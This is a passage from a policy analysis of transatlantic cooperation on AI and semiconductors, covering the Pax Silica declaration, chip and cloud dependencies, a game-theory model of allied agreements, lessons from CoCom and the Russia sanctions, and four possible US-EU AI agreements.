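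The Trump administration wanted the declaration to use "superintelligence", its preferred term for AI. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood the term to mean artificial intelligence. The wording matters because the AI Act legally defines an AI system, and a different term in an international text could create doubt about which systems both texts cover. The Commission largely got what it asked for. The final version has a footnote explaining that, for some participants, the term means artificial intelligence, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on the *Financial Times* and Euronews.

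**Regulatory autonomy.** Washington hopes to use Pax Silica to promote lighter regulation of AI. According to MLex's summary, the June statement on AI opportunity had already committed its signatories to favour pro-growth policies over strict rules. Europeans suspect that the working group on innovation policy will also push for lighter regulation.

EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate on 11 November, but it did not get permission to sign in time for the ceremony. American officials expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission to sign later that week, but they apparently did not. Ten days after the ceremony, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine partners, and none of the four had announced a signature by early December. The delay may only be procedural,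 but the Dutch government was fighting the American bill on ASML's sales in the same weeks, which probably didn't help.

The European worry about definitions is reasonable, but signing seems to carry little risk, since a government could still refuse any particular restriction. Staying out is also risky, because the ten signatories can now set the working groups' agendas, and Europe may later have to either accept their definitions or argue against ten governments that have already adopted them.

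### Building European, buying American

The EU joined Pax Silica the same month the Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package. The package includes the Chips Act 2.0, which aims to make Europe's chip supply more resilient, and the proposal on cloud and AI in which the Commission documented how much of the market foreign companies hold. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on both before they become law.

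The EU's first chips law, adopted in 2023, aimed for 20% of world chip production by 2030, about double the EU's share at the time. In 2025 the EU's auditors thought the EU very unlikely to reach that target and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. All 27 member states called for a second law in September 2025, with international partnerships among their five priorities, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *All EU countries join Semicon Coalition to secure technological leadership* (2025). France signed that call, so it objected to American leadership of Pax Silica, not to cooperation on chips as such.

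European leaders have continued to pursue both approaches. On 2 December 2026, heads of government and technology companies signed a declaration on making Europe a leading force in technology, which the Swedish government published as Regeringskansliet's *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft* (2026). The same day, the French presidency announced a public-private initiative for sovereign European AI research alongside Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Sweden had been one of the first EU members to join Pax Silica, so its government evidently sees no contradiction between the two approaches.

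In its August 2025 trade framework with the United States, the EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, so that the technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". The United States would then try to make the exports easier. Under the same framework, the United States capped its tariffs on most European goods, including chips, at 15%.

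If an advanced chip costs $40,000, the promised $40 billion would buy a million of them, enough for ten of the AI gigafactories the EU is planning. That is a lot by European standards, but less than Nvidia's data-centre business took in during a single quarter in late 2025. The promise has no deadline, and the Commission can't order private companies to buy anything. This makes it closer to a forecast, and a fairly safe one, because anyone who builds a large AI data centre in Europe will probably need American chips anyway. Blablová and colleagues found Nvidia hardware in nearly every AI infrastructure project they examined.

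The security requirements may matter more than the money. Data centres that track their chips and check their customers would address American fears that chips will be diverted to China, and Europeans have no interest in helping smugglers. But requirements "in line with" American rules could mean copying today's rules or following every later change. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for instance, would limit whom a Finnish data centre could serve. European governments would want a say in such rules, which the framework does not give them.

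### The pressure on Europe's digital rules

The framework did not settle the dispute over European regulation. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". American officials count many EU laws on online platforms and digital markets as such barriers, while the Commission insists that its right to regulate was not part of the deal.

In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that a better deal on steel and aluminium depended on changes to their digital rules. The following month, the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named nine possible targets, including Mistral. The US wants Europe as a partner against Chinese AI, and Mistral is the one European company with much hope of competing in the same market.

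In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind most of the president's tariffs did not authorise them. He can still use other laws, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which officials had named in their December threat. It lets the trade representative investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs if the practice unfairly burdens American commerce.

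As of November 2026, Washington was still criticising Europe's approach to AI and pursuing its aims through both partnership texts and tariff threats. The EU can present most of its concessions on AI law so far as its own choice. It has delayed and simplified parts of the AI Act, as many European companies also wanted, but kept the duties on the most capable models. According to Blablová and colleagues, the Commission reported in April that it was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. This would give the two sides a forum to argue about the rules, something they have lacked since the Trade and Technology Council stopped meeting.

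### Layer by layer

The two sides' interests match best where both buy from China, and worst where one sells to the other.

| Layer | Main sellers | Main buyers | Dependence on China | Do interests match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China for most refining; Australia and others for ores | Both sides | Heavy on both sides | Mostly, but they compete for the same alternative supplies |
| Older chips | Chinese, Taiwanese, American and European makers | Car, appliance and machinery makers on both sides | Growing on both sides | Strongly |
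| Advanced chips | American designers, using Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines | Both sides | Little directly, but a war over Taiwan would stop supply | Yes on trade, less on where to build factories |
| Cloud | American companies | Both sides | Little | Poorly |
| Models | American developers; Chinese ones offer free models | Both sides | Little, though some companies use Chinese models | On security more than on sales or regulation |

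China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths and produces almost all its gallium. Building refineries elsewhere is difficult mostly because China can sell so cheaply that a new competitor would go bankrupt, and investors know it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department therefore guaranteed the American producer MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. The market price was about $60, and at that price the government would pay the company the difference of about $50 a kilogram.

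Europe benefits if this breaks China's hold on the market. But suppose an Australian refinery can sell to an American buyer at a guaranteed $110 or to a German one at $60. The German buyer will get nothing until it matches the American price or the refinery has more than American buyers want. A joint price guarantee would avoid that and share the cost among more taxpayers.

Pax Silica doesn't provide such a guarantee. The Atlantic Council points out that Australia and India can't supply all the minerals the members need, and that Washington is planning a separate trade bloc for minerals. It recommends a common fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore, which would give those countries a reason to join.

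China has about a third of the world's capacity to make older "legacy" chips and is adding more. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics make them in Europe, and Texas Instruments, Microchip and GlobalFoundries make them in the United States. The American and European companies compete with each other, but subsidised Chinese production threatens all of them. Their customers are vulnerable too, as European carmakers learned when China stopped Nexperia's exports.

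Protecting chipmakers from Chinese competition doesn't work well if the United States and the EU act separately. If a Chinese factory sells a chip for $1 and the United States imposes a 50% tariff, an American carmaker would have to pay $1.50, so it would switch to a Texas Instruments chip at $1.30. The Chinese factory would then offer its unsold chips in Europe for 80 cents, and Infineon, whose own chip costs $1.10 to make, would lose the order. The American tariff would make Europe's problem worse, and a European tariff would do the same to the United States, so each side gains from coordinating even if it cares only about its own industry.

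Older chips are the best case for an industrial agreement. The Pax Silica signatories have agreed in general terms that overcapacity and dumping are a problem, and neither side would have to lose sales to the other or change its AI law. The Europeans also don't need to share Washington's view of China as a military threat, since overcapacity and dumping endanger Infineon either way.

Restricting imports of older Chinese chips would be difficult. Most older chips cross borders inside finished products, so a tariff on chips alone misses them. Carmakers like low prices, and some European chipmakers produce in China, including STMicroelectronics, which has a manufacturing partnership with the Chinese company Hua Hong. Washington has hesitated too. In December 2025 it found China's practices in this market unfair and announced a new tariff on top of the existing 50%, but set the new rate at zero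 until June 2027.

A requirement on buyers might work better than a tariff. If US and EU carmakers had to get, say, a third of each type of chip from outside China, Chinese factories couldn't drive out every other supplier. The rule would also apply to chips inside imported parts. Cars would cost slightly more, and governments would have to accept this before the next shortage, even though that is when it is hardest to persuade anyone to pay.

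Trade in advanced chips benefits both the US and the EU. American companies sell the chips, Europeans need them, and the factories that make them depend on Dutch machines. Both sides also depend on Taiwan, where a Chinese blockade would stop most of the world's supply.

The US and EU compete over where new chip factories are built. Intel planned a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, with nearly €10 billion in German aid, but cancelled it in July 2025 while continuing to build in Ohio. A month later, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the company. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, while its European factory in Dresden will cost about €10 billion and will not make leading AI chips. For the security of both the US and EU, a factory in either place is better than none. But politicians also want the jobs, and a company that can choose between two governments will ask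 both for more money. The US and EU had agreed to tell each other about chip subsidies through the Trade and Technology Council to avoid this kind of bidding.

Neither the US nor the EU depends on China for cloud services, so China does not give them a common interest in this market. Three American companies hold most of the European market, and each contract a European provider wins is likely to be one they lose. If the new European legislation favoured local providers for public contracts, the US government would almost certainly call it a digital trade barrier.

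The United States also favours its own companies. Under a Commerce Department programme, groups of companies can offer foreign customers complete AI packages with government support. According to the Atlantic Council, non-American companies appear ineligible, and the department's March guidance did not mention Kratsios's offer to include partner countries' leading firms. A European cloud provider therefore faces government-backed American competitors in Europe and apparently can't join the programme to sell abroad.

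Ownership adds to the problem because foreign investors finance most of Europe's new AI data centres, with Americans providing the largest share. Blablová and colleagues note that control over these sites depends on the terms each member state negotiates. A government could require, for example, that a local operator be able to keep the centre running if its owner withdrew, which would cost the investor little in normal times.

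The least damaging compromise is probably for the EU to limit its preference for European providers to the most sensitive public data. American companies would then keep most of their European sales. A French ministry has good reason to keep police or defence records with a provider that answers only to European law, and American agencies place similar demands on their own suppliers. A car rental company doesn't need the same protection. If the EU extended the preference to the whole public sector or beyond, a shared concern about China would not make up for the sales American companies lost.

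American and European officials both want companies in Asia and Africa to use AI models from democratic countries rather than Chinese ones, but they agree much less about which democratic country should supply them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with Mistral, and American developers want both more customers and lighter rules in Europe.

American industry is divided on this, however. A European developer that trained its own frontier model would still need hundreds of thousands of chips, and Nvidia, which already supplies Mistral, would gladly sell them. A European project on the scale Leicht describes would become one of Nvidia's largest customers, but it would also compete with OpenAI.

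## What makes agreements between allies last

The United States and the EU would both gain from keeping cheap Chinese chips from driving out every other supplier, but they have no agreement to prevent it. Governments that want the same result can still disagree about who should pay for it, and each may suspect that the other will drop out if a better option appears. Game theory gives a rough idea of when such agreements hold. The export controls that Western allies kept on the Soviet bloc for 45 years, and those they imposed on Russia in 2022, show what happened in practice.

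### A game between two allies

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two allies decide every year whether to coordinate their controls on a rival. Each payoff covers everything a government cares about, including security, sales and votes.

| | Ally B coordinates | Ally B acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ally A coordinates** | 4 for each | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **Ally A acts alone** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | 2 for each |

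An ally that acts alone while the other coordinates gets 6, because its companies pick up the sales the other's companies gave up. If the allies made this choice only once, each would do better by acting alone whatever the other did, so both would end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would get by coordinating.

Repetition can change this. Assume that a single breach ends cooperation for good, and let *w* be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year. At *w* = 0.9, it values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. A government that keeps its word gets 4 every year, worth 4/(1 − *w*) in total. One that breaks it gets 6 in the first year and 2 in every later year, worth 6 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

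*w* ≥ (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5.

A worse common threat makes the agreement easier to sustain. If AI-assisted attacks became so dangerous that acting separately was worth only 1 to each ally, the requirement would fall to (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4.

A tempting separate deal makes an agreement between allies harder to sustain. If cooperating was worth 4 to an ally, the rival offered it a deal worth 7, and going back to acting separately was worth 2, that ally would need to give the future a weight of at least (7 − 4)/(7 − 2) = 0.6 to stay in the agreement. The 2025 bargain over rare earths and Nvidia's H20 chip, which CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes, is a real example of such a deal.

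The weight depends on both a government's patience and how likely it thinks the agreement is to survive. Suppose a government values next year at 90% of this year, but thinks the agreement has only an even chance of surviving its partner's politics each year. Its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It would keep its word under the worse threat but not under the ordinary one, even though its partner has done nothing wrong yet. Secrecy also raises the required weight. If the partner takes two years to notice a breach, the government that cheats collects 6 twice, and the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

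### Why a long future can delay a deal

This game has only one way to cooperate, so the allies have nothing to bargain over. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) adds a stage in which two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each does better under a different one. They hold out until one gives way, and then the repeated game begins.

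Caring about the future helps states keep a deal, but it also gives them reason to bargain longer for good terms, because they would benefit from those terms for years. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the model's slowest outcome, the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait by his formula is one year. That average doubles to two years if leaders discount the future by only 5% a year.

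Fearon doesn't expect a long standoff every time, and negotiators with many possible compromises may settle quickly. He also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating last only a limited time. This is a reason to prefer a renewable three-year agreement on AI to a permanent one.

States that do not expect any deal to hold have little reason to bargain seriously and may sign something vague. European objections to the definitions in the San Francisco Declaration suggest that governments expected even that non-binding text to have some effect.

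A long future can harm agreements in another way. Tingley finds that when a side expects to lose bargaining strength, caring more about the future gives it more reason to choose a wasteful course now. Europe may be in this position with American AI. If it expects to grow steadily more dependent, spending heavily on its own models today can be rational even if a shared system would be cheaper for everyone.

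### What the numbers leave out

The game assumes that the allies are equals, but the United States and Europe are not equals in AI. Suppose ally A is stronger and gets 3 instead of 2 when both act alone. A now needs a weight of (6 − 4)/(6 − 3) = 0.67, while B still needs only 0.5, so the stronger ally is more likely to leave. If B gave A 0.3 from its gain each year, both would need a little under 0.6. Compensation may therefore have to go to the ally that needs it less, which would be hard to explain to European voters.

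Fearon similarly finds that weaker states accept more lopsided deals, because going without a deal hurts them more. But a state that accepts bad terms for this reason will try to become less dependent, and the deal may last only until the state succeeds.

Governments also change, and a new president may value an agreement less than the predecessor who made it. In the EU, 27 governments have to carry out whatever they agree, and a smuggler can get around a control through a single weak customs office. If each government had a 98% chance of enforcing a control properly in a given year, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all 27 did so would be only 58%.

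Allies have many other reasons to stay on good terms, and they tolerated a lot of cheating during the Cold War. The assumption that one breach ends all cooperation is therefore too harsh.

### CoCom, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, tried to keep advanced technology with military uses from the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, which then applied to every member. CoCom never had a treaty and remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments preferred not to advertise that they were discriminating against Soviet trade.

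CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its export control lists were short and conditions for cooperation were about as good as they get. Its members already belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba repeatedly reminded them why they had allied. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of their total trade.

Members enforced the export controls less strictly in the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item that seemed to have little military value, and by then there were thousands of exceptions a year. The United States asked for them too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles. Exceptions in effect compensated members for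 the controls. They let companies keep some of their sales and probably kept governments from leaving the group, but they also let militarily useful technology reach the Soviets.

One breach also encouraged another. Japan's Toshiba Machine had refused Soviet requests for computer-controlled milling machines but reconsidered when it learned French firms were selling similar equipment. Toshiba and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg then supplied machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the new propellers in 1987. In the game, this would have ended cooperation for good, but CoCom survived until 1994.

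The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Washington imposed sanctions and extended them to European companies. "We have been deeply wounded by a friend," said Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister. European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts. These governments had some reason to feel badly treated, since President Reagan had lifted an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981. Washington dropped the pipeline sanctions in November 1982.

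CoCom's effect is hard to measure. The official who had run the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft, smuggling and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, which shows how rough they are. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did, because Soviet factories struggled to use and spread the technology they obtained. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes instead that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". CoCom is better evidence that an informal agreement can last for decades than that it can contain a rival.

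### The controls on Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the allies could hardly disagree about the threat. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and other countries also imposed controls. The EU went well beyond the common list, and by December 2025 its export bans covered more than 2,100 products, according to *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026).

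European countries gave up most of the sales. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows that, among the allies, Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland had sold Russia the most goods of the kinds on the common list, and that their exports immediately fell steeply. South Korea and Taiwan kept selling significant amounts until early 2023.

The United States did much of the enforcement outside the coalition through secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign banks and companies with penalties for dealing with a sanctioned country. Hilgenstock (2025) considered these sanctions highly effective but warned that only the United States used them aggressively, so its withdrawal would leave the remaining allies with a serious problem.

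Washington pulled back in 2025. *Dropping the Baton* (2025), a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees, counted 141 announcements of new American sanctions or export controls over the war. There were at least 16 in every six-month period under Biden and none in the first six months of Trump's second term. The staff had a political interest in the comparison, and they accept that counting announcements doesn't measure pressure, but a fall to zero is still hard to dismiss.

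By one account, contacts between officials held up better. Vlasiuk, a Ukrainian official, denied reports of a breakdown and said the allies were still exchanging plenty of information (The Kyiv Independent, *US, EU no longer coordinating enforcement of Russia sanctions, media reports*, 2025).

The EU and Britain carried on without the United States. In September 2025 they cut the maximum price at which their companies could help ship Russian crude oil from $60 a barrel to $47.60. They also sanctioned most of the tankers that the Biden administration had targeted. By July 2026 the EU, Britain and the United States all had sanctions on the same 178 ships, according to Brookings' *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions*. The overlap grew while Washington was doing less, because Europe copied an American list. By April 2026 a Washington think tank, FDD (2026), was suggesting that the United States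 copy Europe's restrictions on countries that pass goods on to Russia. The EU added 15 more Russian organisations to its trade restrictions on 25 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026).

European governments were less firm on Russia sanctions when costs rose. A planned EU ban on shipping services for Russian oil now depends on G7 agreement, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Western unity cracks, Ukraine fights to keep Russia sanctions alive*. In May 2026, during a fuel shortage, Britain allowed imports of diesel and jet fuel made from Russian crude. Chatham House's *Confusion over UK sanctions on Russia undermines a Western response* (2026) questioned why Britain had not coordinated this with Europe and Ukraine, or asked allies for fuel first.

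The results are better than this might suggest. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the value of Russia's imports of the 50 types of goods fell by more than half for an extended period, although its arms factories needed more of them. China's share of the supply rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%. In 2025 Russia paid China roughly four times what China's other customers paid. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war.

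Russian weapons still contain Western parts. Ukrainian intelligence has catalogued about 5,800 foreign components, and *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026) attributes about 68% of them to US-based companies. Those companies may not have broken the law, because traders can resell a chip several times before it reaches Russia. *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (GAO, 2025), a study by the US government's auditors, notes that makers don't have to know who owns their products after the first sale.

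### Why some parts held

Both coalitions depended on fear of the target, which rose and fell. CoCom grew lax when relations with Moscow improved, and American action against Russia stopped while President Trump was seeking a deal to end the war. Fear of AI misuse would probably rise and fall too. Governments will promise most in the months after a serious attack, so any agreement they write then has to keep working after that fear fades.

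Agreements between allies can last without a treaty. CoCom lasted 45 years without one, while European judges struck down two formal arrangements for transferring data. Whether an agreement continues when officials do nothing seems to matter more than its legal form. The controls on Russia already in force in January 2025 largely stayed in force because removing them required a decision, and new controls stopped because adding them did too. Allies who want an AI agreement to outlast a change of government should therefore design it to continue automatically and to require as few new decisions from ministers as possible.

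Consulting allies affects both their goodwill and how well export controls work. CoCom's lists applied to every member at once, but Washington announced its recent chip controls on China before its allies had agreed to match them. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile lithography machines. Washington also acted first in the pipeline dispute. The Europeans openly defied that embargo, and it did the Soviet Union little harm.

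Neither CoCom nor the coalition restricting technology exports to China had a good way to compensate those who lost most. CoCom allowed exceptions, and the Biden administration gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to send some restricted technology to their own factories in China. Waivers are easy to grant because they cost governments no money, but each one weakens the controls. Paying for lost sales would keep the controls intact and make the cost visible.

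Staff cost relatively little, yet governments still neglect them. The GAO found that two State Department bureaus had not assessed what would happen to their sanctions work when their extra funding ran out in September 2025. The Trade and Technology Council depended heavily on senior politicians wanting to meet, and it stopped when they no longer did. Specialists who already know their counterparts can keep exchanging information when political relations are poor, but only if their jobs are still funded.

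Export controls tend to expand because a rival switches to whatever they leave out, and Calcara and Meyers expect them to work less well on their own as AI capability spreads from chips into models and software. But a longer list of controlled items means larger losses for each ally. Lind and Mastanduno oppose a new CoCom against China for this reason, since China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and a formal club would force them to choose sides. Their objection is strong against a broad agreement on chips but much weaker against a shared test of whether AI systems help with biological weapons, because such a test wouldn't reduce any ally's sales in China.

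### Four possible AI agreements

Shared testing looks the most durable. CAISI and the AI Office could test the same models with the same methods and exchange the results. Either side would gain little by withholding a finding. If the payoff for breaking the agreement in the game were 4.5 instead of 6, the required weight on future payoffs would be only (4.5 − 4)/(4.5 − 2) = 0.2. Completed work would also remain useful if one side left. The main danger is neglect, so the two bodies should agree to test every major new model automatically and give a few named people several years of funding. Washington may ask what it gets in return, since it has most of the models and the classified knowledge. Europe could offer testers, computing time and expertise in industrial systems that American companies also use.

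Incident reporting has a worse problem with trust. A government may be tempted to withhold a warning that embarrasses one of its companies or describes a flaw its spies would like to use. Its partner might not find out for years, and slow detection raised the requirement to 0.71. The best remedy is to take the decision away from governments. A developer that has to report a serious incident to one authority could be required to send the same report to the other at the same time, or be fined. Governments could keep a narrow exception for secrets. Most reports would come from American developers, so Europe would have to offer something in return. American officials and developers would value reports from European hospitals, banks and power companies about how models fail in use.

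**Access rules** are the most likely to break in a crisis. A president who fears an imminent cyberattack will care very little about next year, so a promise never to restrict a model would not be credible, although the ally would notice a breach immediately, as everyone did in June 2026. A more modest promise has a better chance of lasting. Cleared European defenders would keep their access by default, and any suspension would lapse unless an official renewed it, so inaction would favour the ally. Europe also needs a credible way to respond. A threat to end all cooperation over one suspension is not believable, but a threat to pause a benefit of similar size might be, such as an American developer's priority use of a European data centre.

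Mutual recognition of safety reports would save companies the most work and is the hardest to make last. Even in the narrow version, in which the AI Office judges an American report by European law, both sides would first have to agree on what the report must contain. If Fearon is right, they would probably bargain hard over this, since the format could shape the industry for a decade. The broad version, in which compliance with American rules would be enough, could fail as the data-transfer deals did. A later administration might weaken the American rules, and someone would then ask a European court whether they still gave enough protection.

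A trial could avoid some of this. The two sides could begin with the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, where their rules are already close, and recognise each other's reports on it for three years. If either side dropped the underlying requirement, recognition would end automatically for new models, but reports already accepted would stay valid. Companies could then plan around the arrangement, and either government could leave it without accusing the other of bad faith.
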